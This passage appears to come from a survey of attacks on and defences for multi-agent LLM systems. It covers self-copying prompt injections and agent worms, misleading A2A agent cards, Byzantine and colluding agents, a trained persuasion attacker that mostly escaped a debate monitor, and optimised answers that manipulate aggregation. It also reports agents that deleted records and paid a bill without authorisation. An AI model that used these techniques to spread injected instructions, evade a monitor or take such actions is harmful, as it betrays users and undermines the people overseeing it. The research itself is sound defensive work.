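The first three rows support the claim in the title. The last row shows the claim's limits, because the correction notice already fooled a strong orchestrator that read the files itself.

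Much of the damage came from warnings the weaker agent left out. When Opus 5 read the five forged files directly, it noticed the missing provenance in all 180 runs. The weaker agent, Haiku 4.5, mentioned it in only 96 of its 180 reports. The orchestrator gave the wrong answer in 54 of the 84 runs without that warning and in 21 of the 96 with it. So it sometimes ignored a warning that it would have acted on if it had found the problem itself.

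The attack produced wrong answers to two-option questions, not malicious programs, and the researchers made the orchestrators delegate. It also failed in a code repository, where an agent could check a claim with one search. This is somewhat reassuring for coding agents, but only if the orchestrator makes the search.

### Instructions that copy themselves

Control-flow hijacking needs only one misleading report. An instruction can reach more agents if it also tells each reader to repeat it. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested this in simple multi-agent systems. Each infected agent carried out the attacker's task and included the instruction in its output, where the next agent read it. Self-copying instructions did better than ordinary ones in most scenarios. Triedman and colleagues report that, with GPT-4o, self-copying instructions led to harmful actions more than 80% of the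 time.

Who can read what affects the speed of the spread. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the infection moved faster when all agents shared one message history, and that it followed a logistic curve in decentralised groups. In its standard form, with $I$ infected agents out of $N$ and a spreading rate $\beta$, that curve obeys

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\beta I\left(1-\frac{I}{N}\right).$$

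The infection spreads slowly when few agents can pass the instruction on, fastest when half the group is infected, and slowly again when few remain to infect. This pattern matters more for large populations of agents than for a team of four.

A later study, AgentWorm, measured how an attack spread between agents in OpenClaw, an agent framework used outside the laboratory. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the attack succeeded end to end in 63% of 2,250 trials on an isolated testbed. The infected agent wrote the attack's instruction into its startup file, where it survived restarts, and then passed it to other agents.

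Instructions sent as a web link or an add-on skill travelled more than four hops on average. The tests stopped at five hops, so the true reach may be greater. Instructions passed on only as text averaged three hops, because their meaning degraded as agents reworded them. Even when the harmful command was blocked, an agent could still spread the instructions, and it could become harmful if someone later gave it more permissions.

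*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), a study of how worms spread across platforms, adds that reading a file can be more dangerous for an agent system than writing to one. Traditional data-integrity models focus mainly on who can write to a file, but an agent can become infected just by opening it.

### Misleading self-descriptions and sessions

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets an orchestrator find agents run by other organisations, in addition to those it already knows. Each agent has a card that gives its name, a description and a list of skills. The orchestrator's model reads these cards to choose which agent to give the work to, so a card's author can try to influence the choice before the agent does any work.

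In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found 11 weaknesses in the protocol's specification. They modelled its rules as 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched for harmful sequences that the rules allow. One weakness is that an agent can advertise skills it does not have, receive confidential data and return invented results. Another is that the identifiers of long-running sessions are not tied to an owner, so one client could add tasks to another client's session, read what had accumulated there and influence later exchanges. The analysis shows that the specification permits these attacks, but not how often they would succeed against real orchestrators. Lotfi and colleagues reported the two most serious weaknesses to the protocol's maintainers, who are working with them on changes.

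*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) searched 36.1 million internet domains for the cards that agents publish and found 310 valid ones. Two reviewers classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card contained an instruction for orchestrators to rank its cryptocurrency agent first, which is closer to dishonest advertising than to theft. The reviewers judged only the cards' text, so an agent with a benign card could still behave badly.

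In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) demonstrated attacks on running agents. They compared 975 pairs of simulated business tasks, in which one participant behaved either honestly or maliciously, across the A2A, ANP and BCS protocols. The attacker was a legitimate participant with ordinary permissions. In one task, it changed its description so that a coordinator would choose it as the source of a payment's approval status. The researchers measured whether that first step worked and, if so, whether it harmed the task. The results cover three models, including GPT-5.6 Terra.

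| Protocol | First step succeeded | Harm followed, once it had |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | 97.6–99.9% | 82.8–85.5% |
| ANP | 87.3–91.6% | 62.8–81.4% |
| BCS | 72.2–90.5% | 82.0–97.0% |

Related attacks reused outdated information or attached it to the wrong task or session. On A2A, the first step of these attacks succeeded at least 97.6% of the time and led to harm in 87.1% to 90.0% of those cases. False content sent through ANP nearly always arrived but caused harm in only 7.1% to 19.4% of cases, because later agents often asked for evidence or reinterpreted it. The same model that ran the agents also judged many of the outcomes, so some errors may have gone unnoticed.

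Screening cards before an orchestrator reads them helps, but it can also shut out honest agents. On the real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 89.3% of those the reviewers distrusted and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all the distrusted cards but also flagged 45.7% of the benign ones.

### Separating instructions from content

A stronger defence keeps outside text away from the model that plans the work. In the CaMeL design, one model sees only trusted instructions and writes a program that fixes the possible steps. Another model, which has no tools, processes web pages and files. Content from those pages and files can affect which planned branch the program takes but cannot add a step.

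Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that protecting every agent this way does not protect the system. They built three CaMeL agents on GPT-5.2 and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database record contained a malicious instruction. The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans, but the orchestrator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added an email to an outside address.

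The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction and the outside content through separate channels. The receiving agent's planner sees only the instruction, and its program fetches the content at run time. On a benchmark of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with separately protected agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The small difference between the last two suggests that few of the benchmark's attacks exploited the gap between agents. Multi-CaMeL also made the agents less useful, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

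This design would stop the false error in the invoice example from creating a new task, but it would also stop a genuine error from doing so unless the plan already allowed for it. It does not ensure that the content is true, so if the plan is to install whatever library the research agent recommends, a false recommendation still determines what is installed. CaMeL can add rules about which data may go to which tool, but Peters-Gill and colleagues switched these off in their tests.

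Other defences restrict what a request can trigger. When agents delegate permissions, *DelegateGuard* (2026) ties those permissions to a purpose. *SafeFlow* (2026) traces outside content through the agents' messages to the action it might influence, but it relies on models for part of this tracing, so its evidence can vary between runs.

Liu and colleagues tested a similar control, a guard that checks whether a participant has authority over the decision it is trying to influence and passes any restrictions on to later agents. On finance tasks with MiniMax-M3, the guard cut the success rate of the attack's first step from 86.1% to 53.8%, and the share of those successes that caused harm from 65.5% to 31.2%. But the share of task pairs in which both the honest and the malicious version produced a final result also fell, from about 99.8% to 95.1% on average, and to 76.7% for one class of attack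 on BCS. The results did not have to be correct to count, so these figures may miss some of the guard's disruption to ordinary work.

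## What one compromised agent does to the whole system

An attacker who controls one agent still has to get past the others. If the coding agent in the invoice example writes a script that miscalculates the totals, the reviewer may catch the mistake or pass it on to the user. Researchers study this by making one agent faulty on purpose and comparing the system's results with and without the fault.

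### Making an agent faulty

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used two methods to make agents faulty. AutoTransform has a language model rewrite an agent's standing instructions so that it still does its job but adds errors that are hard to notice. AutoInject doesn't change the agent but adds errors to its messages after it has written them, which gives the researchers exact control over the errors. By default, they corrupted a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message from the faulty agent.

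The 2024 experiments ran six systems on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, with one faulty agent at a time. The last column averages the results over both models and both methods.

| Structure | Systems | How the agents work | Faulty agent | Performance drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | Each agent hands its work to the next | The coder | 23.7% |
| Flat | Camel, SPP | Agents exchange messages as equals | The assistant or programmer | 10.5% |
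| Hierarchical | MAD, AgentVerse | Several agents discuss and another judges the result | One debater or solver | 5.5% |

The four tasks were writing short programs, solving arithmetic questions with hidden traps, translating ambiguous sentences and judging which of two chatbot answers was better. Performance fell most in programming, by 22.6%, followed by arithmetic at 9.9%, judging at 5.4% and translation at 4.7%. One wrong line can make a whole program fail, while a translation with one poor phrase still gets most of its score.

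The paper's results give a figure of 5.5% for the hierarchical systems, but its conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods without explaining how these figures relate to the first.

### Why the hierarchies lost less

Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of the same work. In a debate, the judge receives a faulty debater's answer alongside an honest debater's answer and can compare the two. In a linear system, only the coder writes the code, so the tester can look for faults but has no second version to use instead.

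This explanation depends on duplicated work as much as on hierarchy. The invoice system has an orchestrator at the top, but only one agent writes the script, so its hierarchy would probably protect it much less than MAD's does. The comparison between structures may also be biased, because Self-collaboration and SPP ran only the programming task, where errors did the most harm.

Subtle errors did more damage than obvious ones. The systems handled syntax errors better than code that ran but did the wrong thing. When the researchers raised the share of corrupted lines in a message from 40% to 60%, three systems improved, because the other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. Sometimes an injected error led a system to fix an existing mistake. But all six systems could accept faulty code when it included a false comment that the bug had been corrected.

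The researchers then tried two defences. The Challenger gives every agent an added instruction to question the work it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads all messages and corrects them. The table gives the percentage of programming problems that Self-collaboration solved.

| Condition | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
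| Rewritten instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Altered messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

With rewritten instructions, the two defences together recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 points lost, or 96.4%. This figure is a share of lost performance for one system on one task, although the abstract describes it as recovering "up to 96.4%" of errors. With altered messages, the recovery was about 93%. The result is encouraging because the system already contained models that could spot most of the errors and only needed instructions to look for them. However, the faulty agent did not adapt to the defences, and the Inspector was always honest. An attacker who controlled the Inspector could rewrite every message in the system.

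### How false information spreads between agents

In those experiments, the faulty agent mostly damaged its own work. An attacker can also try to change the other agents' answers. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NetSafe*, placed one attacker among five honest agents, all running GPT-4o mini. Each agent answered a question, read its neighbours' answers and reasoning, and answered again, for ten turns in total. The attacker gave a wrong answer and argued for it. The table shows the honest agents' average accuracy on the first and last turns.

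| Topology | Facts | Commonsense | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5% → 84.2% | 64.9% → 65.4% | 86.6% → 83.7% |
| Cycle | 93.9% → 78.2% | 63.9% → 61.4% | 87.1% → 83.9% |
| Binary tree | 93.9% → 75.0% | 63.2% → 57.5% | 87.6% → 83.0% |
| Star | 95.0% → 66.8% | 64.1% → 53.5% | 86.7% → 84.8% |
| Complete graph | 94.1% → 80.4% | 63.6% → 58.3% | 87.1% → 85.8% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that more connected systems are more vulnerable. The results for the chain and the star fit that conclusion. But the complete graph, which has the most links, outperformed the cycle and the tree on facts and every other topology on maths. One likely reason is that each honest agent in a complete graph reads four other honest agents as well as the attacker.

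Chains did well in NetSafe but badly in most of the original agent-in-the-middle tests. In those tests, the victim's message was a necessary step towards the final answer. In NetSafe, every agent answers the question for itself, and a false claim may need several turns to travel down the chain. NetSafe also has no final vote. With a majority vote, a group whose members are right 67% of the time on average might give the right answer more often than that.

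The kind of falsehood also affected whether it spread. In tests with prejudiced statements, the honest agents recognised the prejudice at least 99.6% of the time on every turn. Violent or otherwise harmful text did not spread either, even when five attackers surrounded one honest agent. Developers train models to recognise such content, but a false historical date contains no similar sign that it is wrong.

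### Random failures call for different designs

A designer who expects breakdowns might reach the opposite conclusion about links. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, studied agents that fail at random. In each round, every agent has a probability $p$ of giving a random answer. If $F(p)$ is the group's accuracy at that error rate, its resilience is

$$R=\frac{1}{F(0)}\int_0^1 F(p)\,dp,$$

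which is its average accuracy over all error rates, divided by its accuracy with no failures. A group whose accuracy never fell would score 1. On a test of legal chess moves with 30 random networks, resilience generally rose as the researchers added agents and links.

Extra agents and links help a group outvote random errors, but each new link can also expose another agent to an attacker's false answer. In NetSafe's star network, going from seven to nine honest agents lowered factual accuracy from 74.9% to 71.1%.

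A false claim can convince more agents without doing proportionally more harm. In the meeting-scheduling test in *Colosseum* (2026), several attackers repeated a false claim that one agent was away all week. In most networks, belief in the claim rose roughly in line with the number of attackers, but the quality of the overall schedule was less affected. The claim affects only the meetings that involve that agent.

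### One attacker and several

The agents in the tests above could give wrong answers but had no tools to misuse. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that gives agents 211 tools in all, some of them harmful. The agents work in simulated teams of four specialists for education, law, finance, healthcare and news. The benchmark has 300 attack cases, ten for each of six kinds of attack in every field, and 100 harmless tasks that measure normal performance.

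Three of the attacks compromise agents by changing their standing instructions. In one, a single "Byzantine" agent (the term usually has a broader meaning) sabotages the work with wrong or nonsensical output. In another, colluding agents cooperate on a malicious task. In the third, contradicting agents with similar jobs give conflicting information. The success rates in the table are averages over ten models, all running in AutoGen.

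| Coordination | One Byzantine agent | Colluding agents | Contradicting agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central orchestrator | 44% | 4% | 10% |
| Fixed turns | 47% | 13% | 23% |
| Agents choose who goes next | 47% | 3% | 14% |

The method of coordination made almost no difference to the single saboteur's success rate, which ranged from 20% to 70% and depended more on the model.

The Byzantine agent only had to spoil the work, whereas the colluding agents had to complete a particular malicious task together, and their score fell when only one did its part. Their low success rates therefore don't show that two attackers are less dangerous than one. Caution also explains little of the low rates. The teams refused in no more than 6% of collusion cases for any model, and in nearly all the rest they tried to carry out the malicious task and failed. In one run, an agent warned that a request to delete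 all quiz records might be malicious and then deleted them. A more capable model that refused as rarely might succeed more often.

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison because it changed the number of attackers while keeping their goal the same. In its tests, five GPT-4o agents debated a question before an orchestrator chose the final answer. One attacker turned 14.8% of correct results into wrong ones. Three attackers turned 28.3% when they argued for the same wrong answer, but only 11.3% when each chose its own. Agreement among the attackers therefore mattered more than their number, although the differences are uncertain because each percentage appears to rest on only 50 to 60 questions.

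### Two experiments that seem to disagree

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) reports that a single Byzantine agent is enough to make a group's rate of agreement collapse. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a group can solve school maths problems even when six of its seven agents are malicious, whereas classical protocols tolerate just under one-third. The two experiments differ in almost every respect.

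| | Berdoz and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Agree on any one of the honest agents' starting numbers | Solve ten selected school maths problems |
| Honest agents | Eight, running Qwen3 14B | One, running GPT-4o mini |
| Other agents | One to four, with instructions to prevent agreement | Six, running GPT-3.5 Turbo with ordinary helpful instructions |
| Success | Every honest agent holds the same valid number when the group stops | The group's final answer is correct |

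In the number game, each honest agent starts with a number between 0 and 50. Every round, all the agents announce a number with a reason, then vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of them vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The attackers won by keeping the group from settling on a number, and almost never got it to settle on an invalid one.

A single attacker cannot veto stopping under these rules, because six votes out of nine are enough and eight of the agents are honest. The honest agents' instructions may have given the attacker more power than the rules did, because one passage required all agents to propose the same number to win. An agent that took this literally would keep waiting for the attacker to agree.

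Even with no Byzantine agents, only 41.6% of runs across two model sizes and three group sizes ended in valid agreement. In the 14-billion-parameter model, adding a warning to the instructions that malicious agents might be present lowered the rate from 75.4% to 59.1% and made honest agents slower to agree.

Zheng and colleagues had a different problem, because the agents they treated as malicious were an older model trying to help, on questions chosen because weaker models often got them wrong. Between 63% and 71% of all first answers were correct, depending on the topology. Even if GPT-4o mini got every question right, the other six agents must have been right about 57% to 67% of the time.

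Suppose each of the six is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, and the seventh agent is always right. A plain majority vote then needs at least three correct answers from the six:

$$P(\text{majority correct})=\sum_{k=3}^{6}\binom{6}{k}(0.6)^k(0.4)^{6-k}\approx 0.82$$

The groups in the experiment got 70% to 90% of the problems right, about as many as a simple vote among mostly competent agents would. The result is therefore not evidence that a group can withstand six attackers.

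### When the aggregation rule measures confidence

In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues used a group in which the six weaker agents really were wrong at the start. First answers were right exactly one time in seven. Their aggregation rule picks the answer whose supporters are most confident on average:

$$\bar{C}(r)=\frac{C_1+C_2+\cdots+C_k}{k}$$

Here $C_1,\dots,C_k$ are the confidence levels of the $k$ agents that support answer $r$, and the answer with the highest average $\bar{C}(r)$ wins. The number of supporters only breaks ties, so one confident agent can overrule six unsure ones. The researchers trained a small classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones and used it to estimate each agent's confidence from its model's internal activity. With this rule, the group's answer was correct on every problem in every topology.

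This method is a good way to find the one competent member of an honest group, but it is weak against an attacker because the system has to read the internal activity of an agent that the attacker may control. A simpler version asks each agent to state its confidence, but a lying agent can always state 100%. That version got only 20% to 40% of safety questions right even with honest agents.

### Whether a checkable answer explains the gap

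Honest agents may resist false claims better when they can check them. An agent can check a maths answer by working through the problem again, but the number game has no right answer to work out, because 17 is as good a choice as 32.

NetSafe is the best test of how the damage varies with the type of question, because it used the same models, attacker and topologies for all three types. Accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% on facts, 7.4% on commonsense questions and 3.2% on maths, relative to its starting level. A confident false claim can make a model less certain of a fact it has to recall, but the model can check a maths answer by redoing the calculation.

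Being able to check answers does not protect a group from many attackers, though. When NetSafe put five attackers in a complete graph, accuracy on maths fell from 89.4% to 44.3%. This is close to the situation Zheng and colleagues describe, where agents really argue for wrong answers, and the group did much worse. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, backdoored agents also cut a group's accuracy on maths to 1% or less once they made up half the group.

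Being able to check a task's output helps only if an honest agent or program does the check, and the check covers the kind of error the attacker makes. Huang and colleagues found that programming suffered more than any other task they tested, even though anyone can check code by running it. Self-collaboration runs its code through an external compiler, and errors that stopped the code from running had little effect on it. Errors that let the code run but produce the wrong result got through.

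So checkability probably explains some of the gap between the two experiments, but the behaviour of the supposed attackers explains more. The measures of success also differ, because the number game requires every honest agent to agree, while a maths group can be right even if some members are wrong.

### Persuading honest agents

An attacker can affect a group's decision by casting a vote or by changing other agents' votes. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun et al., 2026) isolated the second effect. Three honest agents running Qwen3.5 9B debated multiple-choice questions with one attacker for three rounds. Only the honest agents' final answers counted, so the attacker could do damage only by persuading them.

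Most debate experiments create an attacker through instructions alone. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), for example, the attacker is told to commit to a plausible wrong answer and argue for it briefly and without hedging, within the same length limit as the honest agents. Ju and colleagues instead trained their attacker. They first taught a small model to imitate honest agents, using transcripts of earlier debates. The attacker then practised against this model, which takes much less compute than practising against the real group.

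During a debate, the attacker writes several possible messages and uses the imitation to predict how the honest agents would respond to each. It sends the one with the highest predicted effect:

$$n^{\star}=\arg\max_{n}\ \Phi\bigl(\hat{\mathbf{y}}_{\mathcal{B}}^{\,t+1,(n)}\bigr)$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{y}}_{\mathcal{B}}^{\,t+1,(n)}$ stands for the honest agents' predicted answers in the next round after message $n$. $\Phi$ is the average probability that they give the attacker's chosen wrong answer.

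The attack cut the group's accuracy from 69% to 25%, compared with 43% under the strongest earlier attack. A language model monitoring the debates flagged the new attacker in 13% of them and the earlier one in 59%. The attacker needs transcripts of the group's past debates, and in the main tests it also had the honest agents' instructions.

MADBench seems to contradict this, because at most 3.26% of its honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. But its attackers worked from written instructions alone, and its honest agents ran on GPT-4o, a much larger model. The switching rate may also miss some of the harm. In one debate about a film, two honest agents began with the correct answer, *Avatar*. After reading messages from three colluding agents, one called the question inconclusive and the other called it ambiguous. Neither switched to the wrong answer, but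 the orchestrator still chose the attackers' film.

The honest agents' initial answers matter too. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that agents that began in a correct majority ended up with the right answer over 97% of the time. An attack is probably most likely to succeed on questions where the honest agents are already divided or unsure.

An agent can mislead others without being designed to. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested groups of three benign agents on ethical questions. Giving one agent a false fact lowered the group's accuracy from about 88% to 72%, and giving it to all three lowered accuracy to 55%. An agent with a poisoned memory could have the same effect by repeating false information that it treats as true.

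Training can make honest agents harder to persuade. Ju and colleagues collected debates that included their attacker and trained the honest agents to prefer the answers they had given without the attacker. This largely removed the effect of both this attack and the strongest earlier attack. But an agent that always kept its first answer would also resist persuasion and would gain nothing from debate, so the training is useful only if agents still accept good corrections.

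### What decides the damage

An agent that gives instructions can do more harm than one that follows them. In MetaGPT, a faulty product manager left the system with a programming score of 22.0, compared with 26.8 for a faulty engineer. Zheng and colleagues found a larger effect in a star network, where every message passes through the central agent. On safety questions, the group was right 90% of the time when the stronger model was at the centre and 10% when a weaker one was. In MADBench, a compromised orchestrator produced the attacker's answer every time, because it could ignore the debate.

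A wrong answer does limited harm until someone acts on it. One MADBench task asked the agents only to update an address, but a file contained an instruction that led them to an unpaid bill. An agent working alone read the bill but did not pay it. In the group, two of the five agents initially suggested paying, the debate persuaded the other three, and the orchestrator sent $98.70. Debate usually reduced the effect of attacks on factual answers, but it made unauthorised actions more common in this kind of office task. If the orchestrator had been unable to send money, the same debate would have produced only a bad recommendation.

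To check a compromised agent's work, the other agents need evidence that the attacker did not supply. The reviewer in the invoice example can run the script on a few invoices and add up the totals separately. But it cannot check a supplier's new bank details if its only source is the research agent's report.

**Aggregation.** A majority vote fails when attackers who agree with one another outnumber the honest agents. An orchestrator that weighs evidence can do better. In another MADBench case, three of the five agents had read forged documents and gave the same wrong name, but the orchestrator compared the evidence and chose the correct name. How well this works depends heavily on the model. With three colluding agents, the attack's success rate fell from 28.3% on GPT-4o to 6.9% on GPT-5 and 3.3% on GPT-6 Astra. Some of that drop may come from weaker attackers, since the newer models may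 also have been less willing to argue for a wrong answer.

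## Why security research assumes some agents are compromised

An attacker may reach an agent through its model, its memory or its messages, and a designer cannot know in advance which route will work. Many security researchers therefore assume that the attacker controls some of the agents and ask whether the rest of the system can still produce the right result. Computer scientists reasoned this way decades before language models existed.

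### Four agents and one liar

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease imagined generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. The traitors stood for computers that fail by sending conflicting information to different parts of a system. A solution must ensure that all the honest participants follow the same order and, if the commander is honest, that they follow the order the commander gave.

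Suppose an orchestrator tells two agents, A and B, whether to pay an invoice. A is told to pay, but B reports that it was told not to. A cannot tell whether B is lying or the orchestrator gave them different orders. Because A must obey an honest orchestrator, it has to pay whenever it receives these two messages, in case B is the liar. But if the orchestrator is the liar, B has been told not to pay and hears from A that the order was to pay, so by the same reasoning B must refuse. The two honest agents then do different things, so no rule works with three agents.

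A fourth agent, C, solves the problem. A, B and C tell one another what the orchestrator said, and each follows the majority of the three versions it has. If C lies about an order to pay, A and B still have two true copies each. If the orchestrator lies by telling A and B to pay and C not to, all three agents end up with the same versions, two for paying and one against, so they all pay. In general, $n$ agents can tolerate $f$ liars only if

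$$n\ge 3f+1.$$

Two liars therefore require seven agents, and three require ten. The bound applies to unsigned messages. If the orchestrator signs its orders, B cannot forge one, and three agents are enough to handle one liar.

The bound only concerns whether agents can agree, and four agents that have all read the same false web page can agree on a malicious library. A simple majority of honest agents, or $2f+1$ agents in total, is enough when a question has a right answer, every honest agent finds it, and a trustworthy program counts the votes. This is one reason work on language models often assumes an honest majority rather than the two-thirds of the classical problem.

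### Byzantine agents that are language models

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, adapt the classical definitions. They call an agent Byzantine if it sends unreliable information in at least one round, and they distinguish two kinds. A faulty agent follows the protocol but gives wrong answers because of errors or limited ability, so it counts as both honest and Byzantine. An adversarial agent ignores the protocol and may, for example, tell its neighbours different things. They group the two together because other agents cannot tell whether wrong information is accidental or deliberate.

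Lee and colleagues limit the number of Byzantine agents around each agent, not the number in the whole system. If $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of agent $i$'s neighbours, a set $S$ of Byzantine agents is F-local when

$$|\mathcal{N}_i\cap S|\le F\quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ outside } S.$$

In a ring of nine agents, for example, every third agent could be compromised and each of the others would still have only one compromised neighbour. The compromised set would be 1-local, although it contains a third of the agents.

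A local limit is useful only if the network has enough links to route around the bad agents. Lee and colleagues measure this with r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with $r$ or more neighbours outside that group. Their method requires the network to be $(F+1)$-robust, so the invoice system must be 2-robust to tolerate even one compromised agent. If its specialists talk only to the orchestrator, it is only 1-robust, because any two specialists, taken as groups of one, each have a single neighbour outside their group.

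In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself. It discards up to $F$ of those that score lower than its own answer, then revises its answer using the rest. This avoids the weakness in Zheng and colleagues' rule, which can rely on each agent's stated confidence. Lee and colleagues compared the two using four strong agents, two weaker ones and one adversary that always claimed 100% confidence. The table shows average accuracy before and after discussion in a complete graph.

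| Test and method | Strong agents | Weaker agents |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, stated confidence | 81% → 50% | 23% → 49% |
| Maths, agents score one another | 81% → 78% | 26% → 34% |
| Commonsense, stated confidence | 85% → 17% | 72% → 17% |
| Commonsense, agents score one another | 83% → 82% | 77% → 80% |

The commonsense test had only 30 questions, but a fall from 85% to 17% is too large to put down to chance.

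Lee and colleagues set $F$ to three because they counted the two weaker agents as Byzantine too. The classical bound would then require ten agents, and they had seven. Their method guarantees only that the answers an agent keeps score at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This is weaker than guaranteeing agreement, so it doesn't contradict the bound. The agent's own model does the scoring, so a false answer that it scores highly will pass.

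Berdoz and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about applying the classical guarantees to language models. The guarantees apply to deterministic algorithms, which always respond to the same messages in the same way. A language model may respond differently each time, and an honest one can misread the protocol it is supposed to follow.

### How recent papers describe the attacker

The assumption takes different forms. In the benchmark by Kavathekar and colleagues, the attacker may compromise one or more agents and knows the agents' roles and tools but not the details of their models. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) proposes a system for open peer-to-peer networks, in which some agents write answers and others judge them. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) studies a manager agent that gives each part of a task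 to a group of agents and combines their answers.

| Paper | Agents assumed compromised | How control arises | How the tests imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavathekar and colleagues | One or more | Someone changes an agent's standing instructions | The same way |
| Jo | A minority of the writers and a minority of the judges | Malicious agents operate on an open network | Writers insert adverts or change numbers, and judges give them full marks |
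| Lee and colleagues | At most F neighbours of any other agent | Any cause, including honest error | One adversary and two weak models among seven agents |
| Wang and colleagues | One or more, with a minority in each group for the defence to work | A third party supplies the agent, its operator is malicious, or someone breaks into its computer | Two agents in a group of ten send answers written by the attacker |

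Other papers do not assume that the attacker controls an agent. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), the attacker cannot change the model or the software around it and controls only one input, such as the user's request, a web page, a memory or an add-on skill. *ChannelGuard* (2026) assumes that malicious instructions can appear in requests, tool results, shared memory and messages between agents. Its defence screens text at six points in the system. This suits an honest agent that someone is trying to mislead, but it is less useful against an agent that is already malicious, which needs no outside instructions and can word its messages to pass the screen.

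A few papers chosen for their relevance can show how researchers word the assumption, but not how common it is. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* covers 116 papers and classes 26 of them as work on attacks against multi-agent systems or the wider agent ecosystem, but that is not a count of papers that assume a compromised agent. The assumption may be unusual outside security research. Jo wrote in 2025 that most multi-agent frameworks treated errors as unintentional hallucinations and did not account for malicious agents.

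The papers support the assumption by citing attacks of the kinds described earlier. Jo cites backdoors. Kavathekar and colleagues cite BadAgent and the backdoors of Yang and colleagues, and the survey by Jing and colleagues adds Prompt Infection and Trojan Hippo. Some of the other support is close to circular. Wang and colleagues cite the benchmark by Kavathekar and colleagues for attacks by malicious agents, but the benchmark creates those agents by editing their instructions, so it shows what a compromised agent can do without showing how an outsider would compromise one.

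### The case for assuming compromise

The strongest reason to assume that some agents are compromised is that researchers have demonstrated several ways to compromise them, some of which require only a web page that an agent will read. Each additional agent also brings its own inputs, tools, memory and perhaps supplier, so an attacker has more places to start in a larger system.

A guarantee that holds whatever an agent sends also means the designer doesn't have to predict the attack. If a group of coding agents can produce a correct script even when one of them behaves arbitrarily, it can do so whether the cause is a backdoor, a false memory or an attack nobody has invented yet.

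But the guarantee covers only the group's answer. If a compromised coding agent uploads the invoices while it tests its script, the other agents can outvote its script, but the invoices will still have leaked. A system that uses voting therefore still needs to limit each agent's permissions.

The number of compromised agents to expect depends heavily on whether they fail independently. As an illustration, suppose a system has nine agents and each has a 5% chance of being compromised. The 5% is invented, since nobody has measured the real rate. If the agents are independent, the chance that at least one is compromised is

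$$1-0.95^9\approx 0.37,$$

and the chance that a majority is compromised is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}(0.05)^k(0.95)^{9-k}\approx 0.000033,$$

or about 1 in 30,000. If all nine run on one model and a backdoor compromises them together, both chances are 5%. The table adds a case in between, where three models each run three agents. It also gives the chance that three or more agents are compromised, because nine agents can tolerate only two under the classical bound.

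| Arrangement | At least one | Three or more | A majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine independent agents | 37% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| Three models with three agents each | 14% | 14% | 0.7% |
| One model for all nine | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Sharing one model makes it less likely that any agent is compromised, but about 1,500 times more likely that the attacker controls a majority. The agents' independence therefore matters more than their number. A company that runs nine copies of the same model may overestimate its protection, because a backdoor in that model compromises all nine. Using different models helps, but the agents can still read the same poisoned page or share the same memory.

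### Optimised answers and a rule based on similarity

A minority of compromised agents can still win if the method for combining answers is weak. Wang and colleagues tested this with an attack they call ReMA (response manipulation attacks). If $R$ is the set of answers from a group, $R'$ the answers the attacker controls, $\mathcal{A}$ the aggregation rule and $y^*$ the correct result, the attacker looks for

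$$\min_{R'}\ \Pr\bigl(\mathcal{A}(R)=y^*\bigr).$$

In the targeted version, the attacker instead maximises the probability of a particular wrong result.

The attacker searches for these answers with a private copy of the system. One model writes several sets of malicious answers, a stand-in for the manager combines each set with honest answers, and a third model scores the outcome and suggests improvements. The best sets go into the next round, for up to 15 rounds. Some malicious answers openly tell the manager what to conclude, while others hide the wrong answer in plausible reasoning. If the attacker cannot see the honest agents' answers, substitute agents supply similar ones. If the attacker does not know the aggregation rule or the manager's model, the attacker tries several in the search.

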